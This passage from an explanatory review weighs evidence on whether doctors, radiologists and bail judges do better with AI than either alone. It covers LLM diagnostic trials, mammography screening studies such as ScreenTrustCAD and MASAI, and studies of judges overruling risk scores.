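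Both workflows still did much better than the 76% in the earlier trial, and Everett and colleagues credit the design of their collaborative chatbot. That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to the plain chatbot or the collaborative one. Everett and colleagues report that 32% of the earlier participants were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 8% of their own. The rise from 75% to 82% also includes whatever doctors gain from looking at a case twice.

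In the trial, GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases and found that GPT-4's diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3% of cases when it had not seen the doctor's answers and in 48% when it had.

An AI that repeats the doctor's opinion adds less information, and a doctor who treats its agreement as confirmation counts their own opinion twice. About 96% of participants said seeing GPT-4's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

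This might be why doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. They may also have anchored on its answers, which would raise their average score but lower it on the cases GPT-4 got wrong.

### Kidney specialists and GPT-5

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, on up to ten difficult kidney cases each. Doctors in the AI group gave their own answer, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had produced beforehand, and could then revise their answer. They wrote no prompts. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

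Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, doctors with GPT-5 were right 57.5% of the time, and GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. The researchers call the comparison with GPT-5 alone descriptive because it doesn't adjust for the same doctor answering several cases.

Bad prompts can't explain this gap. In 178 instances, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but doctors corrected only 85 of these answers and kept the other 93. Campagner and colleagues found the same stubbornness among clinicians using image-reading AI. This pattern supports the idea that doctors dismiss suggestions that contradict their first impression.

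If the doctors had accepted all 93, their accuracy would have reached roughly 92%, well above the 77.1% measured for GPT-5 alone. That estimate may be too high, because it implies that doctors were right on about 60% of the cases GPT-5 got wrong, although their first answers were right only 25% of the time overall. The suggestions they saw may have been more accurate than GPT-5 was when measured alone.

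Doctors changed only one of their 69 correct first answers to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. But the 69 appears to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so the risk for a doctor who received bad advice was probably higher than 1 in 69.

Before seeing any suggestion, doctors in the trial's AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, even though random assignment should have made the groups similar. Chance may explain some of the difference, or doctors may try less hard when they know help is coming. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a safer measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group. Even the 20-point figure may overstate what doctors would gain in practice, because the comparison group had no other sources to consult.

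The last column of the table shows how much of the AI's lead over unaided doctors survived when doctors used it.

| Trial | Human alone | Joint system | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
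| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when AI alone outperformed people alone, people working with the AI gained somewhat more than half of its advantage. The first trial, which gets most of the attention, is the outlier. Its doctors had access to a general-purpose chatbot but had little experience using one.

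Training doctors to use AI may help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The gain is unusually large, but those two figures can't show how much of it came from the course.

### Do the model's reasons help?

If doctors reject a model's good suggestions because they can't tell which ones are good, seeing its reasoning might help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases, each with a scan and a short description. One group worked without AI. The other groups each saw one type of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument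 for one diagnosis.

The step-by-step argument raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI. The diagnosis by itself raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helps doctors catch its mistakes, but their data support this only in comparison with the list of diagnoses, not with a single diagnosis given without reasons. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time with the list, about 30% with the step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% with the diagnosis alone.

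Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where its answer was equally good or bad in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage. The advantage remained in another of their analyses, which adjusted statistically for GPT-4's accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether the step-by-step format helps radiologists beyond giving them more accurate advice, and one trial with about 25 radiologists in each group is unlikely to settle this.

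### A new model against doctors with an old one

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the five management cases to o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It scored a median of 89%, compared with 41% for the doctors with GPT-4 in the original trial. This gap is much larger, but the doctors used a different model, so it doesn't show that an AI is twice as good without a doctor involved.

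But the doctors used an older model, GPT-4, which alone had scored 42% on these cases, about the same as the doctors who used it. In Brodeur and colleagues' statistical model, o1-preview beat GPT-4 alone by 41.0 points and doctors with GPT-4 by 41.9, so nearly all of the gap comes from the difference between the two models. The study did not test doctors working with o1-preview, who might have scored 60% or 90%. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures only the model's performance.

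The pattern was different on the six diagnostic cases, where the median score was 97% for o1-preview, 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for doctors with GPT-4. Most of the gap between o1-preview and the doctors was therefore already present in the original trial, between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it. The estimated lead of o1-preview over doctors with GPT-4 was 18.6 points, but with only six cases the interval runs from −2.0 to 39.3.

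Comparing new answers with old ones has other problems. Brodeur and colleagues had their own graders mark o1-preview's answers, and graders can differ in strictness. The original trial also found that the marking scheme for the management cases rewards longer answers. A letter reproduced in allenlimd's blog post *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* argues that the 55-point gap between o1-preview and doctors with ordinary resources can't be clearly attributed to the model being better than doctors. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the *Science* version drops the word "superhuman" and adds a warning that tidy cases may exaggerate how well AI would do with real hospital data.

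### Who did the work in the AI-alone arm?

In all of these trials, the AI's score depended heavily on work that people had done. Somebody had already interviewed and examined the patient, decided which tests to order and written up the results. Goh and colleagues then chose six cases from a collection of 105, leaving out very simple and extremely rare ones, and refined their prompt by trial and error. A researcher pasted in that prompt with the questions from the answer sheet, whereas the doctors in the trial had to write their own prompts.

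The 92% is a fair estimate of what a doctor could have scored by giving GPT-4 a well-prepared case and a well-written prompt, then copying its answer. It doesn't measure how GPT-4 would do if patients described their symptoms to it directly. Bentegeac and colleagues similarly caution that their own results can't by themselves justify replacing doctors with AI. Their cases supplied selected information and led towards a single diagnosis.

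Written cases also take away much of what a doctor could contribute. On a ward, a doctor might notice that a patient is struggling to breathe, or ask a question that nobody has asked yet. In a vignette, the doctor and the language model read the same few paragraphs, which is close to the high overlap that rules out synergy in Amin and colleagues' model. The two can still draw on different knowledge and experience, but a trial built on vignettes can't include broken-leg cases, so it could easily miss synergy that exists in practice.

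Vignettes can also overstate the model's ability. Everett and colleagues note that language models train on text that includes many cases written in this format. The format also skips the stage at which doctors decide what to look for. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard vignettes and found that the models were consistently worst at listing the possible diagnoses, and better at the final diagnosis and at treatment. A model that can name the disease once the evidence has been gathered may be less useful at the start, when a doctor needs to know which diseases to rule out.

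Some newer systems work through a diagnosis in steps. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, Microsoft has built one that simulates a panel of experts. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. This comparison was between the AI alone and doctors alone, so we can't infer from it how doctors would do with the system's help.

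### Records from real patients

In another experiment, closer to ordinary practice, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors each proposed diagnoses from what was in the record at three points in the patient's stay. Two other doctors rated the answers without being told which came from o1, and they could almost never tell. The table shows how often o1 and each senior doctor gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

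| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better doctor was 12 points at triage but less than 3 at admission, where the differences were no longer significant. A model that helps most when information is scarce could be valuable in an emergency department. This result seems to conflict with Rao and colleagues' finding that models are weakest at listing possible diagnoses. The two may be compatible, because Rao and colleagues compared models' performance across tasks, while Brodeur and colleagues compared a model with doctors, who also find triage hard.

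The experiment compared o1 with only two doctors, who worked from written records without seeing the patients. The model relied on notes by staff who had seen the patients and chosen what to write down. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says that o1 would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Gustavo Carneiro, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions about a patient in real time. The experiment did not test doctors working with o1, so it can't show whether the hospital's doctors would have done better with o1 than o1 did alone.

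A recent review by Chen and colleagues, cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, suggests that the AI's advantage shrinks in more realistic settings. The review covered 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which only 19 were randomised trials that used real-world data. Language models outperformed the human comparison group in 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies presumably used models older than GPT-5, so the 33% may already be out of date. The trend with realism is more likely to persist, because even a much better model can't use facts that nobody has recorded.

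None of the trials above had doctors use a model while treating real patients. An AI-alone arm would be difficult to include in such a trial, since somebody has to examine the patients and take responsibility for their care. Comparing doctors with and without a model can only establish augmentation, meaning that doctors do better with the model than without it. Researchers could cheaply add a comparison with the model alone by saving its own answer for each patient before the doctor sees it, then scoring that answer once the diagnosis is known.

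## Does joint reading help in medical imaging?

Researchers often name medical imaging as the field where doctors and AI do best together. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel and colleagues, *JAMA*, August 2026) argues that AI alone will probably overtake doctors who use AI at tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the article makes an exception only for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. Two of its four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care, so this concession goes against their interests. *Augmentation or erosion?* also finds that the evidence that AI helps is strongest for perceptual tasks in breast screening and colonoscopy.

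Most large imaging trials have studied breast screening. In these trials, radiologists with AI usually found more cancers than radiologists without it, often with much less work. But the trials rarely tested AI alone. In the one that came closest, adding a radiologist to the AI helped find a few more cancers but caused many more false alarms.

### From scan to recall

In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) separately. In the Swedish procedure, if either of them flags something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the scan and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, which may lead to a biopsy. AI can enter this process in several ways:

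- As a second reader, the AI replaces one of the two radiologists. It reads the scan independently, and a flag from either the AI or the radiologist sends the scan to the discussion.
- As a third reader, the AI works alongside both radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives a reason for wanting one: the German programme found only about 70% to 72% of cancers in 2011–2016, despite double reading.
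- For triage, the AI reads first and gives each scan a risk score. Scans with low scores go to one radiologist, and scans with high scores go to two.
- For detection support, the AI marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist sees the marks while reading.
- When it reads alone, the AI passes a scan as normal and no radiologist looks at it. The AI could in principle also decide whom to recall, but none of the trials below let it.

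### Why finding more cancers isn't enough

In cancer screening, acting on a flag from either reader misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms than relying on one reader. Suppose 100 women with cancer and 10,000 women without it attend screening. A radiologist and an AI each flag 80 of the women with cancer and 500 of those without it, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged |
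|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 80 | 500 |
| AI alone | 80 | 500 |
| Either one flags the scan | 96 | 975 |
| Both flag the scan | 64 | 25 |

With the same readers making the same judgements, a study would report synergy for the "either" rule if it counted only detected cancers, and for the "both" rule if it counted only false alarms.

A fairer test compares the pair with the AI at the same number of false alarms. We can lower the score at which the AI flags a scan until it also flags 975 healthy women. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for women with cancer and one for women without, it would then find about 88 cancers. The pair found 96, so its advantage doesn't come only from flagging more women.

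Radiologists and AI may miss many of the same cancers. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 cancers, and 16 of those are the same. Together they would find 84, more than the 80 that each finds alone. Suppose their false alarms overlap too, so that together they flag 900 healthy women. If the AI's threshold were lowered until it flagged 900 healthy women by itself, it would find about 87 cancers, more than the pair.

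### ScreenTrustCAD

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, came closest to a three-arm study of breast screening. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 55,581 women screened between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and a commercial AI each read every scan independently. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it. Because the researchers recorded who had flagged each scan, they could count the flags, recalls and cancers under four arrangements.

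| First readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist plus AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists plus AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

One radiologist plus AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 73 fewer women. Replacing the second radiologist also saved one reading per woman but required more discussions.

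The comparison with AI alone is less clear. One radiologist plus AI found 15 more cancers than AI alone but recalled 680 more women who did not have cancer, or about 45 for each extra cancer. By design, the pair could not find fewer cancers than the AI, because the pair's flags included all of the AI's. Dembrower and colleagues write that synergy between a human reader and AI increases sensitivity, the share of cancers found. Whether there is synergy overall depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer.

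Subtracting rows shows what each side contributed. The AI flagged 1,898 scans that neither radiologist had flagged. After discussion, 87 of the women were recalled, and 19 of those recalled had cancer, about one in five. The radiologists flagged 2,840 scans that the AI had not, which led to 855 recalls and 23 cancers, about one cancer per 37 recalls. The radiologists and the AI missed different cancers, but the cancers that only radiologists caught came with far more false alarms.

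The discussion stage explains some of this contrast. When only the AI had flagged a scan, the radiologists in the discussion knew that two colleagues had found nothing. Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more reluctant to recall the woman, so they may have recalled only the most obvious cases and dismissed some real cancers.

The "AI alone" arrangement also relied heavily on radiologists. They discussed all 3,162 scans that the AI flagged and recalled only 861 women. Recalling every woman whose scan was flagged would have raised the recall rate from 1.5% to 5.7%. The arrangement is therefore a joint system in which AI selects the scans and radiologists decide which women to recall. It found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, interval 0.93 to 1.04) and recalled 47% fewer women, which is arguably the best result in the table.

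The trial can't measure how many cancers all three readers missed, because women whom nobody flagged had no further tests. It also doesn't report results for a single radiologist alone. The radiologists in the discussions could see the AI's markings on every scan, so even the two-radiologist results include some help from AI. Lunit, which makes the AI, helped fund the study, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). In June 2023, the hospital switched to one radiologist with AI.

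### MASAI

MASAI, also in Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme. According to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading. There was no AI-alone group, so the trial can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. The human baseline is also demanding, because it is two radiologists rather than one.

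In the AI-supported reading tested by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. The trial tested triage and marking together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that false positives did not rise significantly and that the number of readings fell by 44%. These results are strong evidence that AI augments radiologists' work.

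Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They count interval cancers, which screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
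| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was equal, so a higher rate of false alarms did not cause the difference.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announces a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is the observed difference in interval cancers, but it isn't statistically significant. The data fit anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial's actual finding is that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, which is what it was designed to test.

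The two results also suggest that many of the extra cancers were slow-growing. If AI had mainly found cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years, finding 1.4 more per 1,000 women should have prevented roughly 1.4 interval cancers, but the observed fall was only 0.2. Every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even one that would never have caused harm. Early treatment may still benefit many of these women, but two years of follow-up can't show how many.

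Another limitation, which Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports from the trial's authors, is that all the scans came from one manufacturer's machines.

A Norwegian study gives a rough idea of how MASAI's AI might have done without radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that 87% of the cancers found at screening received a score of 10 from the version used in MASAI, and 93.5% did from a newer version. But about a tenth of scans in MASAI scored 10, while in the trial's first analysis, radiologists in the AI group had recalled only 2.2% of women. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have led to four to five times as many recalls. A higher threshold would reduce that number but miss more cancers.

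### Results from other programmes

MASAI is not the only study to report higher detection without more false alarms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of German screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports PRAIM's results and those of the Danish programme before and after it introduced AI. AI-STREAM tested AI in South Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each scan.

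| Study | Cancers per 1,000, without AI | Cancers per 1,000, with AI | Effect on recalls or false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 5.7 | 6.7 | Recalls 3.8% without AI, 3.7% with it |
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 | False positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6% |
| AI-STREAM | 5.0 | 5.7 | No significant change in recalls |

Because false alarms did not rise, AI probably helped radiologists tell cancer from healthy tissue rather than just making them more willing to flag scans. None of these studies assigned women to the two conditions at random, so other differences may explain part of the gains. The Danish figures, for instance, would also include the effects of any other change in the programme between the two periods.

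*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and reports a detection ratio of 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55. It advises against using this number because the three trials tested different uses of AI. ScreenTrustCAD replaced a radiologist with AI, MASAI changed how many radiologists read each scan, and AI-STREAM gave AI to a single reader.

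### Scans that no radiologist reads

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial in which AI passed about two-thirds of scans as normal with no radiologist involved. Two radiologists read each of the remaining scans with AI support. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same scans.

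The partly automated arrangement cut radiologists' workload by 64%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under the standard arrangement, but the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about six more false alarms for each extra cancer, close to the standard arrangement's ratio. Having radiologists skip the scans that AI read alone saved work but couldn't reveal new cancers, so the extra ones must have come from the third of scans that radiologists read with AI support.

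A study of past scans comes closer to a full test of synergy because it includes all three conditions and both kinds of error. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an arrangement in which AI clears scans it classifies as normal with high confidence and assists radiologists with the rest.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average unaided radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
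| Joint system | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The joint system beat both the radiologist and the AI on both measures, which a rule that acts on either reader's flag could not have done. The radiologist alone did better than the AI alone, so the result fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. However, the test used old scans, and screening had caught all the cancers in it, so an AI could not get credit for finding a cancer that everyone missed at the time.

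AI alone looks better when studies follow patients for longer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and counted cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read the scan. Its specificity was slightly lower, 94.3% compared with 95.2%. For every 1,000 women, the AI would therefore have flagged about 1.8 more cancers and nine more healthy women than the first radiologist, before any discussion.

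This comparison was with one radiologist, but British screening uses two. When the researchers ran the AI on new scans at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, its scores had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold. ScreenTrustCAD had a milder version of this problem. Its researchers chose a threshold that they expected to raise detection by 2%, but detection rose by 4%. The balance between missed cancers and false alarms can therefore change when a hospital starts using an AI, even if the AI stays the same.

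Durak, Medetalibeyoglu and colleagues (2026) describe a system outside breast screening, ChestLink, which has European certification to read chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports 36.4% of normal scans by itself and reaches a sensitivity of 99.9% by leaving most scans, including the remaining normal ones, to people.

A British trial may give better evidence on replacing readers. It is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second radiologist, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). A human would still read each woman's mammogram, so the trial will mainly test AI as a second reader, not AI alone.

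### Is imaging really an exception?

Joint reading seems to suit breast screening because radiologists and AI are about equally good at it, and two readers of similar accuracy who miss different cancers have the most to gain from each other. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review that found AI ahead in experiments where radiologists read a prepared set of scans, with an average AUC of 0.87 against the radiologists' 0.81. (AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher score to a random scan with cancer than to a random scan without it.) But on scans from ordinary screening, the AI did about as well as the radiologists who had originally read them.

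Other kinds of imaging don't reliably meet these conditions. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment was better than most radiologists, but giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. In the knee MRI study and two of the endoscopy studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the AI was better than the clinicians, and clinicians who used it also did worse than the AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* rates the evidence on AI alone as weak for fractures and chest X-rays. For fractures, the radiologist did better than the AI in the study that checked answers against CT scans.

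Imaging mostly follows the same rule as other tasks, and breast screening is a case where joint reading helps. That could change if AI pulls ahead of radiologists. The Norwegian study suggests this may not happen soon, since four AI models tested on Norwegian screening data all had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93. That range could be close to the limit of what a mammogram reveals, or it could reflect the data that all four had in common.

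### Which radiologists benefit?

Average results can hide large differences between radiologists. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* describes a 2024 analysis in *Nature Medicine* of 140 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's estimated probabilities were from the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

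Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, the largest improvement by any radiologist was 1.4 points, and the largest decline was 1.3. The researchers split the radiologists in half by how much AI had helped them and corrected for random variation. The upper half improved by 0.47 points on average, and the lower half got worse by 0.36. Sorting people by their results tends to exaggerate the gap between the halves, and the correction may not fully remove this effect.

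Radiologists' years in practice, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools made no significant difference overall to how much they benefited. When the researchers combined all three factors to predict who would gain more, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09.

This seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. But experienced radiologists may also gain less from correct suggestions because they already know more of the answers, and the two differences could cancel out.

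Radiologists' skill without AI did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either. A simple analysis of the same data suggests that it did, but that analysis uses the same scans to measure both skill and improvement. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some scans will probably do better on them next time even without AI, which makes weaker radiologists appear to gain more. When the researchers measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer significant. Martin did find that less accurate radiologists gained more, using all 227 participants and a different measure of accuracy, so the question isn't fully settled.

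How much the AI helped radiologists depended much more on its accuracy on each scan than on the radiologist's background. When its prediction was within 20 points of the reference answer, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by about 17 points. Only 371 assessments were in this second group, compared with about 176,000 in the first. Predictions that were too low did less harm than predictions that were too high by the same amount.

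A hospital therefore can't assume that AI will help its junior radiologists and leave its senior ones unaffected. The researchers suggest testing each radiologist with and without the AI on scans typical of the hospital's own patients. Since the typical effect was less than half a point, each radiologist would probably have to read many scans before the hospital could tell whether the AI was helping.

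## What happens in courts, business and creative work?

Judges and hiring managers who overrule a score usually make worse decisions than if they had followed it, although some judges do better. In recent experiments on stock ordering and written work, people and AI together reportedly did better than either alone. But many of these studies lack one of the three conditions. Courts and employers also never learn how the people they turned down would have behaved.

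### Bail and the missing outcomes

In the United States, a bail judge decides soon after an arrest whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The judge mainly has to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. Researchers call either outcome "pretrial misconduct".

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on bail cases from New York City. The researchers simulated what would happen if the model chose whom to jail. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges in the data had never seen the model's predictions, so the study compares judges against the model and can't show how well they would decide together.

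The simulation also had to account for missing outcomes. A defendant in jail can't skip a court date, so the records show misconduct only among defendants whom judges released, which is known as the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose 100 defendants have low risk scores. Judges release 80 of them, and 8 of those 80 (10%) go on to miss court or commit a crime. A rule that released all 100 would have a misconduct rate between 8% and 28%, depending on how many of the 20 jailed defendants would have done the same. If the judges jailed those 20 because of something worrying that the score missed, the rate for all 100 would be higher than 10%, and using 10% as the estimate would make the algorithm look better than it is.

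Researchers can get around the missing outcomes for jailed defendants because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released. They used the model to pick the riskiest of these for hypothetical jailing until the jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges, then compared the crime rates. This works because all the defendants picked this way had been released, so their behaviour after release is known.

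### Judges who overrule a score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had received risk scores since the mid-2000s and could depart from them. The version they studied adds up points for facts such as age and criminal record. It gives the judge two ratings from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Judges often overruled the recommendation, both to release defendants and to detain them.

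A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if they predict it well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the score at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is

judge's misconduct rate − score's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate.

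A judge who follows the score's ranking but is stricter or more lenient than its recommendations gets a zero. A positive number means the judge ranks defendants less accurately than the score does.

They also use differences between judges to estimate the score's misconduct rate, but they extrapolate. In the example above, suppose that judges who release 70% of low-score defendants see 9% misconduct, those who release 80% see 10%, and those who release 90% see 11%. Extending that line suggests that releasing all of them would lead to 12%. Without extrapolating, they could only have said that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the score, depending on how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

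In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the score when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The two groups of judges had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, and they overruled the score about equally often and for seemingly similar defendants. The one notable difference was that the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

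The successful judges seem to differ from the rest in how they use facts that the score leaves out. Angelova and colleagues built a statistical copy of the judges, a second algorithm that predicted their release decisions from the information in the score. The successful judges did better than their copy, so they must have gained something from other information. The rest did worse than theirs, which suggests the other information mostly made their decisions less consistent.

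The less successful judges put too much weight on weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address, and too little on strong ones. They also overreacted to dramatic events, becoming more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they said they gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail than the successful judges did. The successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

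These successful overrides look like Meehl's broken-leg cases. They show that an average loss doesn't rule out gains for a skilled minority. However, every judge in the study saw the score, so there was no human-alone condition. The study shows that 10% of judges with the score beat the score alone, but not that they did better than they would have without it.

A court that wanted to let only the successful judges overrule the score would have trouble finding them. It couldn't pick them out by experience, and a judge's raw misconduct rate reflects leniency as well as skill. The court would need a long record of each judge's cases and an analysis much like this one.

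### Aims that the score doesn't measure

A judge who overrules a score may not be making a prediction error. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequity. A judge might release a parent of small children despite a high chance of a missed court date, because jail would do the family more harm. If the parent did miss it, that would count against the judge's accuracy, even though the judge expected it.

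This is less of a problem in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still break that rule or care about some kinds of misconduct more than others. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and for defendants grouped by race, age and education. The results were similar, so different aims probably don't explain why most judges did worse. A comparison with a score for a single aim would be much harder to interpret at sentencing, where the law lets judges weigh several.

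Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change what judges risk by making certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the person commits a crime. If so, judges' agreement with a recommendation doesn't show that they found it informative.

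### A trial that favours the judge

In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment for some randomly chosen cases and not for others. This design let them compare the judge alone, the judge with the assessment, and the algorithm alone. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The algorithm alone would have been less accurate than the judge, with or without the assessment.

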